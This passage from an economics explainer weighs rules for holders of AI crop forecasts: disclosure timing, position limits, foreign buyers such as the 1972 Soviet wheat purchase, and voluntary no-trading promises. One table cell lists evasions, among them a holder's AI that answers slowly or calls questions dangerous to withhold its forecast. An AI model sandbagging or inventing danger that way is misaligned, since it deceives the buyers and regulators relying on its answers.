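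| Public forecaster that sees the failure in June | People who can still act in June | Taxpayers; the holder, if it hasn't finished buying | Leaks by the public forecaster's staff | Buy in May |
| Sale to nine other traders at a regulated price | The nine traders; people who rely on the price, which reaches about $7.82 | The holder | Whether it kept a better model or used it first | Answer slowly, or call the question dangerous |
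| No trading by the holder | People who would have sold to it | The holder; southern farmers, who get no warning | Trades by related firms and favoured customers | Sell the forecast to one fund, or buy real grain |
| Batch auctions | Dealers and ordinary traders, slightly | The fastest trading firms | Nothing about the forecast | No need to |

Requiring the holder to publish at once would be best for the southern farmers, but regulators would have to prove what an AI had forecast in May, and a holder that expected to earn nothing might never build the system. Letting it trade for a week before publishing would give farmers nearly as much warning. The holder would lose little if it could finish buying in that week and people believed the forecast, because the price would then jump to almost $8 and it would have its $75 million by the middle of May. Regulators would need a different rule for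 short-lived forecasts, such as a forecast of next week's crop report, because the report would be out before the holder had to publish.

Limits on the size of a position are much easier to enforce, because regulators don't have to know why anyone is trading. US regulators already limit speculators' positions in wheat futures, though the limit is well above the holder's 50 million bushels. If the limit were 20 million, the price would rise only to $6.40. The holder would pay $6.20 on average and make $36 million. Its profit would fall by 52%, but the price rise that serves as a warning to farmers would shrink by 60%.

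### Foreign holders and voluntary promises

The SEC left foreign governments and most foreign companies out of Regulation FD, but the EU's regulation applies to anyone in the world who trades instruments listed on European markets. Neither can do much about a foreign state that buys physical grain. In the summer of 1972 the Soviet Union, which knew how badly its harvest was going, quietly bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop from several grain companies. Each company knew about its own sales but not the total, and prices rose sharply once the scale became clear.

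Congress responded by making exporters report their foreign sales, with very large ones now due by the next working day. The rule works even if the buyer is outside the reach of American law, because it applies to the sellers. Enforcing it also doesn't require knowing what the buyer foresaw. Publishing large trades promptly could limit a foreign holder in the same way, since others could copy its purchases before it finished buying. The holder could respond by splitting its orders among many buyers, as the Soviet Union in effect did with its sellers.

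Voluntary promises could cover holders that no law covers. An AI company has a commercial reason to promise not to trade, because banks and grain merchants would take their questions elsewhere if they suspected it of trading against them. It could let an outside auditor check its accounts to confirm that it was keeping the promise. A hedge fund has no such customers, and a promise not to trade would end its business.

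A promise not to trade that only some holders make, or a ban that covers only one country's holders, can also make things worse. Suppose nine of the ten competing holders in the earlier example stop trading. The remaining one then takes $5,000 from uninformed traders, more than the $2,875 that all ten took together, and the price becomes less accurate. If a country stopped only its own holders from trading, its farmers and savers could therefore lose more than before, and most of the money would go abroad.
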